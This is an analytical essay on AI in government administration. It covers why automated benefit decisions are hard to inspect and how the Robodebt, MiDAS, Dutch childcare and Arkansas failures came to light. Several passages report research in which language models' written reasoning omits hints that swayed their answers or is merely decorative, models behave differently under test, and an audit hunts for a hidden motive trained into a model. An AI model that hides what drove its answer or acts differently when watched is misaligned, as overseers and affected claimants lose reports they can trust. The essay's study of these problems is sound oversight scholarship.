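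These parallels explain how power could move, but they aren't evidence that it has. Niu's data, from ten countries, concern whether failures become public. The Ming case fits best because it depends only on how much effort checking takes. The Qin case fits worst because Zhao Gao was testing who would obey him and punished those who told the truth. The people who train a chatbot need not want to mislead officials, and an official can ask the chatbot for the opposite case or consult a colleague without fear of prosecution. The argument also depends on a verification gap. If Joan's file had only 12 pages, the official could read them all, and the draft would just be a convenience.

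### The case that AI could make government easier to understand

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from a similar shortage of human attention but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It focuses on the courts, legislators and citizens who have to understand an agency from outside.

New technology creates problems that only experts can handle, so governments set up expert agencies. But the more expert an agency becomes, the less outsiders can understand and control it. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. He traces it in the United States to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. Judges had little idea whether a particular freight rate was reasonable, so they learned to check whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. A century later, Justice John Paul Stevens said in a technical dispute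 about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

The procedures multiplied until they were themselves hard to follow. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble although the law requires a "concise" statement.

Caputo uses scrutability to mean how readily courts, legislators and the public can understand what the government does, including why a decision came out as it did and who was responsible for it. Scrutability is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility.

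He argues that AI could improve scrutability because it is "cognitive infrastructure". An agency is partly an arrangement for thinking, in which rules, hierarchies and tools let people remember and work out more than they could alone. The US Social Security Administration, for example, used punch cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months. But earlier tools like these mostly produced more material for the same few people to read. AI could work on the material itself by putting a technical record into plain language, picking out the assumptions behind a conclusion, and letting a judge search a huge file for answers with little effort.

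Caputo expects the most from AI in high-volume work with fairly settled criteria, such as deciding Joan's claim. If her claim were refused, AI could write her a personal explanation. In technical rulemaking, it could help people work through the evidence without settling scientific disputes. When a decision turns on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, he thinks AI should set out the options and leave the choice to people. He also proposes new legal duties to document and audit the systems. He says it is uncertain whether AI will develop in the right way, whether the change will be politically possible, and whether agencies and courts could manage it well.

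Niu and Caputo disagree more about which tasks AI makes easier than about the technology itself. AI clearly makes a long file easier to read, but whether it makes the file easier to check depends on the design. If each sentence of a summary links to a page in Joan's file, a judge can confirm that sentence in seconds. But if the summary leaves out the pharmacist's note, no link will lead the judge to it. Caputo's case is therefore stronger for mistakes in what an AI system states than for mistakes in what it omits.

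### Is AI an actor?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats certain AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and businesses. It counts something as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. It does not claim that these AI systems are conscious or should be legal persons. On this view, a bank that freezes an account because fraud software flagged it is responding to another actor's decision. A market does not qualify, although it affects everyone, because it has no clear boundary and issues no decisions of its own.

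The test does reflect how offices come to depend on a system, since one that an office has built its procedures around can even influence the design of the system that replaces it. But the test seems too broad, because it would also seem to cover the Dutch speed cameras of the 1990s, which had a clear boundary and issued fines that drivers had to respond to and few could avoid. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do list other qualities that a camera mostly lacks, such as combining information from very large numbers of people.

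The comparison with corporations is also weak on accountability, where Joan most needs it. The law treats a company as an actor partly so that people can sue it and collect damages from its assets. A benefits model has no assets and cannot face consequences, so it cannot be the accountable party in Bovens's sense. Calling the model an actor may help an overseer notice how much it affects, but Joan would still need to bring her complaint against the agency.

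### The case for continuity

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that treating large models as agents in the making is a category error. It groups AI with earlier "social technologies" such as markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations among people. All of them reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can handle, such as prices and census categories. A language model is a summary of an enormous amount of text. Someone who uses it seems to be dealing with a machine but is dealing indirectly with everyone who wrote that text, whom the essay calls an "assemblage of people".

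On this account, AI is part of a history that began with the Industrial Revolution, and it raises familiar questions about what a summary leaves out and who gains power from it. But the essay also points out that developers train these models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. If Joan's injury is unusual, a model may handle her case badly without any warning.

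Another objection is that bureaucracies have always been opaque. Nobody could inspect the mind of the Dutch official who thought a student with a car could pay for his own education. Fourcade and Gordon acknowledge that critics have long called administration closed and unaccountable, and that much of administrative law exists to answer them. They also report that scholars commissioned by a US federal advisory body argued that algorithms might leave a fuller record to challenge than human officials do, because someone has to write the agency's priorities into them. This may be true of written rules, but it is less convincing for a neural network, whose weights explain little. Algorithms that change as they train on new data are also hard to fit into administrative law, which usually assumes that a rule stays fixed.

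Saying that the state sees and decides through AI can also hide the people who chose the system. In Idaho, a new budget tool sharply cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people. It took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to find the cause, which was a series of gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet. Although the "algorithm" was not at fault, Fourcade and Gordon argue that the idea of one gave officials political cover. But people had decided to buy the tool, set its thresholds, and keep using it after the complaints began. A theory that power is shifting to machines could help future officials make the same excuse.

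The three objections weaken the claim that AI has transformed the state as a whole, but they don't refute the narrower claim that AI can become the only practical way for a particular office to learn the facts. The same program can be a tool in one office and a medium in another. If Joan's caseworker reads her medical letters and then looks at the software's summary, the software is a tool, because the caseworker can compare the summary with the letters. If the caseworker reads only the summary, the software is the medium through which the agency sees her.

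### When the checker relies on the same system

This difference matters most to people who check the agency's work. In the earlier example, the program misreads the date of Joan's injury. An inspector who compares her refusal with the date in the agency's database will find that they match, because both came from the same misreading.

Some simple arithmetic makes the point. Suppose the program gets a crucial date wrong in 10 percent of files, and an inspector who reads the original letters overlooks 10 percent of those errors. The share of files with an undetected error is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that the check misses it:

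0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent

If the inspector runs the letters through the same program and it repeats every mistake, the check misses everything:

0.10 × 1 = 0.10, or 10 percent

The inspection then costs money and provides a reassuring signature, but catches none of these errors. A different company's model would probably catch more, though perhaps not as many as a careful human reader, because models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes. If it repeated half of the first program's errors, 5 percent of files would still contain an undetected error.

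Niu applies the same reasoning to an agency's record of success. A department that conceals its problems can produce the same clean report as one that solves them, and a minister who sees only the report cannot tell which kind of department produced it. When a system's own scores are the evidence that it works, it "grades its own homework", a phrase Niu takes from earlier research on how targets distort behaviour. Niu's proposed remedies include logging the documents that a system retrieved but left out.

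Legal powers alone do not fix this. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state's authority over digital systems from its use of those systems to govern. It points out that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. A regulator that relies on the agency's own software to check is in an even weaker position.

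Joan would have a version of the same problem if she asked the agency's chatbot whether her refusal was correct and it answered from the same extracted date. Her case is a modest example of a sweeping claim by Kingsmith (2026). *From rule of law to rule of algorithm* argues that generative AI builds the informational environment in which citizens act, whereas earlier government software only classified and ranked them. Caputo suggests that agencies offer chatbots that explain proposed rules and cite the underlying documents. This would help people understand a rule, but people who want to challenge the agency would also need a source that it doesn't run.

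An independent check has to get the facts from another source, such as the original letters, a phone call to Joan's doctor, or Joan herself. This need not be very expensive. At ten hours a file, reading a random sample of 200 files by hand would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one inspector's working year. If a fault affected 2 percent of all claims, the sample would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one affected file (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98), though the inspector would still have to recognise the fault. It may be harder to keep staff who can read a medical file without the software.

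## Why are these systems hard to inspect?

An inspector who reads Joan Pell's original letters can discover that the system was wrong to refuse her. But the inspector has to examine the system itself to learn why it made the mistake and how many other people it has refused for the same reason.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and they need different remedies. An agency or supplier may keep a system secret to protect a product from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. Disclosure would solve that. An inspector may have the code but lack the skill to read it, and the inspectorate can then train or hire someone. Or the system may be so complex that a skilled person with full access still can't explain its results, a problem that neither disclosure nor training solves.

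Some problems that are easily blamed on complexity have another cause. For example, the mistakes in Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet took four years to find, and complexity can't explain the delay.

### Too many steps, or no way to understand them

Philosophers of science encountered the problem of complexity in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements that bear on whether its result is justified. A process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all because of human limits. Most simulations are essentially opaque because they involve far more calculations than any person or group could follow.

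Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that defining opacity as not knowing all the relevant elements of a method leaves unclear which elements matter. A scientist can know every element of a climate model if the elements are large, such as the sea level calculated for one year, but if each element is a single addition, most hardly seem worth knowing. Beisbart proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

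This version is more useful for oversight. The payroll program at Joan's agency does more arithmetic each month than anyone could check by hand, but an accountant can explain every payslip.

Opacity also depends on who is inspecting the system and how much time they have. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) counts a process as opaque if the responsible person cannot follow its steps in time. A computer's summary of Joan's 300-page file might be opaque to an official with 45 minutes but not to an inspector with a week.

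### A score that a clerk can recompute

Suppose Joan's agency uses a points score to choose claims for a fraud check:

| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Tax records show a wage in a month of benefit (W) | 3 |
| New bank account in the past 60 days (B) | 2 |
| No doctor's letter on file (L) | 1 |

A claim with 4 or more points gets a check. Joan received some late holiday pay after she stopped driving, and the agency has lost her doctor's letter, so she scores 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. A clerk can confirm this in seconds and tell her that a new copy of the letter would lower her score to 3. The clerk can also see that the rule wrongly treats holiday pay as evidence of work.

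Now suppose the agency trains a neural network instead. It gives a computer 50,000 old claims, each with the same three facts and a note of whether investigators found fraud. The computer starts with random weights, compares its scores with the known outcomes, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A tiny network might end up with the following calculation, in which each letter is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false (the weights are invented):

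h₁ = max(0, 2W − L)

h₂ = max(0, B + 2L − 1)

score = 2h₁ + h₂

For Joan, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so her score is 3 and she avoids a check. If she sends in the letter, h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ becomes 0, and her score rises to 4. But for someone with no wage and no new account, sending in the letter lowers the score from 1 to 0. A missing letter isn't worth a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the other facts. There is also no official who decided that it should work this way and could explain why.

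An inspector could still fully understand this network, because three yes-or-no facts allow only eight different claims, and the inspector could list the score for each in a table. With 30 facts, the table would need more than a billion rows, while a points score would still have only 30 numbers to read. A network that reads medical letters has far more possible inputs. Its rule is all of its arithmetic, and it doesn't contain a shorter version that someone could print out.

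### What each kind of access shows

An overseer who sees only a system's answers can still learn a lot by submitting pairs of cases that differ in one detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this for seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A separate language model suggested details that might matter, software added or removed each one, and a statistical test checked whether decisions shifted. In a test over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants with the same finances. Religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

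An official reading one loan decision at a time would almost certainly have missed this. But the method can find only the effects of details that a person or program varies. It also can't establish which facts the system had about Joan on the day it refused her.

A log can show what a system did if it records the input, the output, the model version and any documents the system looked up. It might show that the program recorded the wrong date for Joan's injury, but it would not show what in the hospital's letter caused the misreading.

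Source code is most useful when people wrote the rules, because the code then contains them. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the software that decides eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California, where failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add. Nearly the same code could run a network that detects fraud or one that recognises cats, because the two differ in their weights.

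An inspector with a copy of the weights can run the exact model in private as often as necessary, and the supplier can't change it during the inspection. Specialists also need the weights to study what happens inside the model. But an inspector learns little from just reading the numbers, as the toy network shows.

A model's training data show what it had to learn from, but not exactly how it will behave. Someone who knew that Amazon had mostly hired men might have predicted that its hiring tool would be biased against women, but would have had to test the tool to find out that it marked down mentions of women's colleges and women's sports. The training data for large language models contain far more text than anyone could read, and an outside developer usually holds them and may treat them as a trade secret. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may then rely on the developer's general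 test results instead of testing the model on their own work.

The access an inspector should ask for therefore depends on the system. For the VA's survivor benefit, that would be the code. For a language model that summarises medical files, good logs and unlimited testing would probably be more useful.

### Calculating which facts mattered

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for a result. One simple method is to change a single input and recalculate the result. In the toy network, Joan's score is 3. Without the wage it would be 1, so the wage contributes 2 points. With the doctor's letter on file it would be 4, so the missing letter contributes −1.

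A popular alternative, the Shapley value, is a fact's average effect on the score when Joan's facts are added one at a time, in every possible order, to a claim in which none of them is true. Adding the wage first raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding it after the missing letter raises it from 1 to 3, so its average effect is 3 points. The missing letter adds 1 point if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its average effect is zero.

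Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley values make for a tidy report because they add up to Joan's score. But an agency could also cite them to say that the missing letter had no effect on her score, even though sending it in would trigger a fraud check. An agency that gives people attributions needs to explain what they measure. For large networks, the attributions are also only approximations that hold near the case in question and may not apply to the next claimant.

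### Asking the model to explain itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Officials could read it to find out what drove Joan's refusal, but only if it shows what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by planting a cue that sways the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary model from the same company.

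Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without help and then again with six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and larger models were not consistently better. It was only 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when the hint was that the model had picked that answer in an earlier conversation. Benefit files contain many similar hints, including consultants' opinions and previous refusals.

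Joan would normally see only the final answer, which reveals much less. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning chains but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

The exact rates are uncertain. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. He also found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent in 2025. Young's more explicit hints and looser definition of acknowledgement may explain much of the difference. The experiments still show that a chain of thought often leaves out something that changed the answer.

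A chain can also contain sensible steps that have little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the model should now get it wrong. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, did so in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths problems and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning tasks. On the maths problems, it usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

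Two other teams found signs of the same thing by looking at when a model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the final answer from the internal numbers of two large models. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could predict the answer long before a reader of the written reasoning could. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning looked more like genuine work. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, and that the remaining steps don't change its probability. If a model settles on refusing Joan in its second paragraph, ten more paragraphs may look like careful consideration without affecting the decision.

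Agencies can also use a language model to explain a decision that another system made. The explanation may be true but useless. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including the American rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which barred it. A model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family spent the money and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

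Arunkumar calculated from the rules whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. Among refusals with several possible grounds, 37 percent of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full failed this test. The leading commercial models passed in 92 to 99 percent of cases, and weaker models improved when the prompt asked for every rule that applied. Arunkumar also tried the check an agency would most naturally use, which is to ask another language model whether the reasons were correct, but that model approved nearly all of the explanations. A strong model caught the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

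### How far researchers can see inside

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network's internal calculations do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports clear progress. By mid-2024, researchers could pick out features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in models with billions of weights. But the survey also describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow. It lists false confidence from a partial understanding among the risks of the field's own methods.

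A more recent method describes a model's internal numbers in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the numbers from them. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original numbers. An inspector without technical training could read these descriptions, which is an advantage over earlier methods.

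Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers trained a small model to have a hidden motive and an auditor tried to identify it. The new tool raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent, so the auditor still failed most of the time. The tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details, and producing them is too expensive for routine use on long documents. Finding a hidden motive is also different from explaining one refusal, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a benefits inspector could expect. For now, the tool seems better suited to suggesting what to test than to proving why Joan's claim failed.

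### A system that keeps changing

These methods all work best when the inspector can examine the same system that dealt with Joan, which is hard to arrange with language models.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The same file can therefore lead to a refusal in one run and a grant in another. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a claim like Joan's in 10 percent of runs. An inspector who runs the claim once has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, and one who runs it 20 times still has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Users can reduce the randomness of some models, but not every supplier offers the setting, and Arunkumar tested the leading commercial models without it. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

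Suppliers replace or adjust their models, sometimes without telling users. One possible reason Young gives for his high DeepSeek-R1 figure is that the model he reached through an online service had changed since the earlier study. If a specialist can't rule out such a change, a benefits office probably can't either. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also treat some updates as amendments to the rule the system applies, so those updates would need a new legal process.

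It may be hard to tell which updates warrant this, because a small change to the agency's own instructions could affect more claims than a new model does. A practical test would be to rerun a fixed set of old claims after every change, several times each to allow for chance, and count how many outcomes differ.

The documents change as well. If someone removes a duplicate letter from Joan's file, the pharmacist's note about her painkillers, which just missed the top ten passages in the earlier example, might now reach the language model. An inspector who repeated the search a month later would get a summary that mentions the drowsiness and might conclude that the official had ignored it. To prevent this, the log has to keep the passages the model received as well as the question.

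Finally, several models may work in a chain. One might extract dates from Joan's letters, another summarise her file, and a third draft the refusal. Each starts from the previous model's output. Jia and Mu tested a similar situation by making models continue from a corrupted step. When they changed a number in a hard arithmetic problem, the error reached the final answer 64.5 percent of the time. A model trained for reasoning passed on fewer errors. These were small models, and newer ones may well do better, but an inspector who has only the final letter still can't tell which model in the chain made the mistake.

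Schliesser compares this with air accidents. Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash, and he argues that language models have no equivalent. Even when investigators know that a model's output contributed to a failure, they may be unable to tell which instruction or internal state produced it. He is probably right about internal states, but investigators can test the effect of instructions and documents by repeating the event, which they can't do with a plane crash. If the agency has kept the model, the instructions and the passages, they can run Joan's claim a hundred times with the pharmacist's note and a hundred times without it, and compare the number of refusals. They can't do this if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model or the agency saved only the letter.

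## How did past failures come to light?

The best-documented failures of automated government had little to do with complexity, though complexity is an obstacle for inspectors. Of the four systems below, two used rules that a clerk could follow, a third used a longer set of rules, and only the Dutch system learned from past cases.

| System | In use | What it worked out | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
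| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Whether someone on benefits had earned more than they reported | About 433,000 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | Whether an unemployed person had committed fraud | About 40,000 |
| Childcare benefit risk model, Netherlands | 2013–2019 | How likely an application was to be wrong | More than 40,000 parents in the whole affair |
| Home care algorithm, Arkansas | 2016–2018 | How many hours of care a disabled person needed | Probably thousands |

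### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme by Australia's Department of Human Services to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's wages for the year from tax records, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the wages the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded money if they couldn't.

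Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. The worker truthfully reports earning nothing in those months. Tax records show A$26,000 for the year, so the system calculates:

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

It therefore assumes that the worker hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. To see what this does to the debt, take a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the department would demand:

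13 × 450 = A$5,850

The worker owes nothing. The average is A$1,000 too low for the first half of the year, but this doesn't cancel the error because the worker wasn't claiming anything then. An auditor who checked the tax data and the division would have found both correct. The mistake was treating an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, when the law based the benefit on actual fortnightly income.

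The average would have been about right for someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that averaging worked badly for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had averaged incomes before, but LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that it did so rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under the older system, staff investigated around 20,000 of the 300,000 mismatches that computers found each year. The automated scheme could send out about 20,000 notices a week.

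In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers learned in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. It was part of a package that officials expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

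People who received the letters complained, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The ombudsman relied on officials for the legal history, and according to the commission, another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the inquiry. The inquiry's failure allowed the scheme to resume after the report and run for another two and a half years.

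A tribunal that heard individual appeals also rejected averaging many times, but each ruling settled one person's debt, and the department kept sending letters to everyone else. The scheme ended in November 2019, after a legal aid organisation brought a test case and the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. By then, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

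Redress took much longer and depended on documents. The government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. A new government then set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. It released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These gave the lawyers grounds to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

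The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) replaced the earlier settlement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more. Many victims can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The last payments are due by July 2028. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after a relative died in connection with a debt. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected. Withnell and Wilson are unlikely to be prosecuted, because key admissions they made to the commission cannot be used in a criminal trial.

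### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state had lost revenue in the recession, and its auditor had criticised the agency for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties. MiDAS followed logic trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

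MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the reports differed. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, the system automatically made a finding of fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person wrote that they had made an honest mistake. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no rule that could establish whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

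MiDAS allegedly also made the same mistake as Robodebt. According to the claims summarised in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), it found fraud whenever a person reported no income for a week in a quarter during which they had earned something. Under that rule, the system would wrongly find fraud if a cook worked in January and truthfully reported no income when claiming benefits in March.

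Penalties could be four times the alleged overpayment. In 2015 the agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming in 2013, to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380. It had posted its questionnaire to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended, and she says she didn't see it. Other letters went to old addresses. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the software issued a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could take money from wages. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910. The agency seized his tax refund anyway, and didn't accept until September 2015 that he had done nothing wrong.

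Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that, when the state reviewed some of them, 93 percent of the findings were wrong. The error rate in the remaining cases is unclear, which is one reason estimates of the number of victims vary. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives about 40,000. People wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was an accident.

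The agency had rejected some good advice. A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire make clear that people had to reply. In its new form, the agency instead dropped the warning that silence would count as fraud. Stephen Geskey, the agency's head of policy, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

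Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters made the problem public. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) mentions the station's year of reports on innocent people facing large fines. Staff had also warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings turned off in August 2015. Most official checks came later. The US Department of Labor formally found in November 2015 that the practice broke federal rules, and the state auditor criticised the agency's notices in April 2016. Appeal results had been an earlier sign of the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals.

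Michigan later refunded money, reviewed old cases and banned fraud findings based only on a mismatch found by a computer. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages, and in January 2024 another state court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people. But in 2023 an appeals court ruled that Geskey and the director were immune from the remaining federal claims, partly because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). An official who adopts a new kind of system may therefore be safer from a lawsuit than one who breaks a familiar rule.

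### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays a childcare benefit, which is separate from the child benefit scheme described earlier. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

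The harshest part of the affair was an all-or-nothing rule that officials applied after choosing whom to investigate. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs, and those who couldn't prove they had paid all of it could lose the entire benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. If the benefit were reduced to 90 percent of the €9,800 actually paid, she would keep €8,820 and owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax administration could demand back the full €9,000. It also refused normal repayment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

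The model was therefore only one cause of the harm. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing a whole childminding agency, and some families had faced the same rule before the model existed. The learned risk score does not account for all of the more than 40,000 parents whom the government has recognised as victims. But the model helped determine who would face the rule, and people without Dutch nationality were more exposed to it.

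Parents and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the tax administration for years before most politicians paid attention. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of a few hundred families and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set her memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, together with two members of parliament, eventually worked out what had happened.

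The courts were another check that failed. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent with a good lawyer and complete papers could still lose. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, emphasised rigid enforcement, weak safeguards and limited remedies in an assessment cited by Niu. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, but the government was still assessing and compensating people in 2025.

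### The Arkansas home care algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began putting the nurses' answers to a questionnaire into an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Some people got more care, but Legal Aid of Arkansas estimated that nearly half got less. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

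The nurses could no longer change the number of hours, and they couldn't explain it. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, heard the same complaint from one client after another and took the state to court. The software company's mistakes in coding the algorithm came to light only during the litigation. The program failed to account properly for cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, and it had another error concerning diabetes.

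In Arkansas, access to the code and to people who understood it mattered. But fixing the code would not have restored everyone's care, because the state had also chosen how many hours each group would get. A judge struck down the system in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, and Arkansas replaced it with a different assessment.

### Why readable rules were not enough

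If the Australian government had published Robodebt's formula in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have found the flaw quickly. Publication would have helped in Michigan too, since a rule that treats a failure to respond as fraud is hard to defend in public. But the officials in charge of both systems already had access to the rules and had received warnings about them. They continued because they expected the systems to bring in money, and because the people who objected had no power to stop them.

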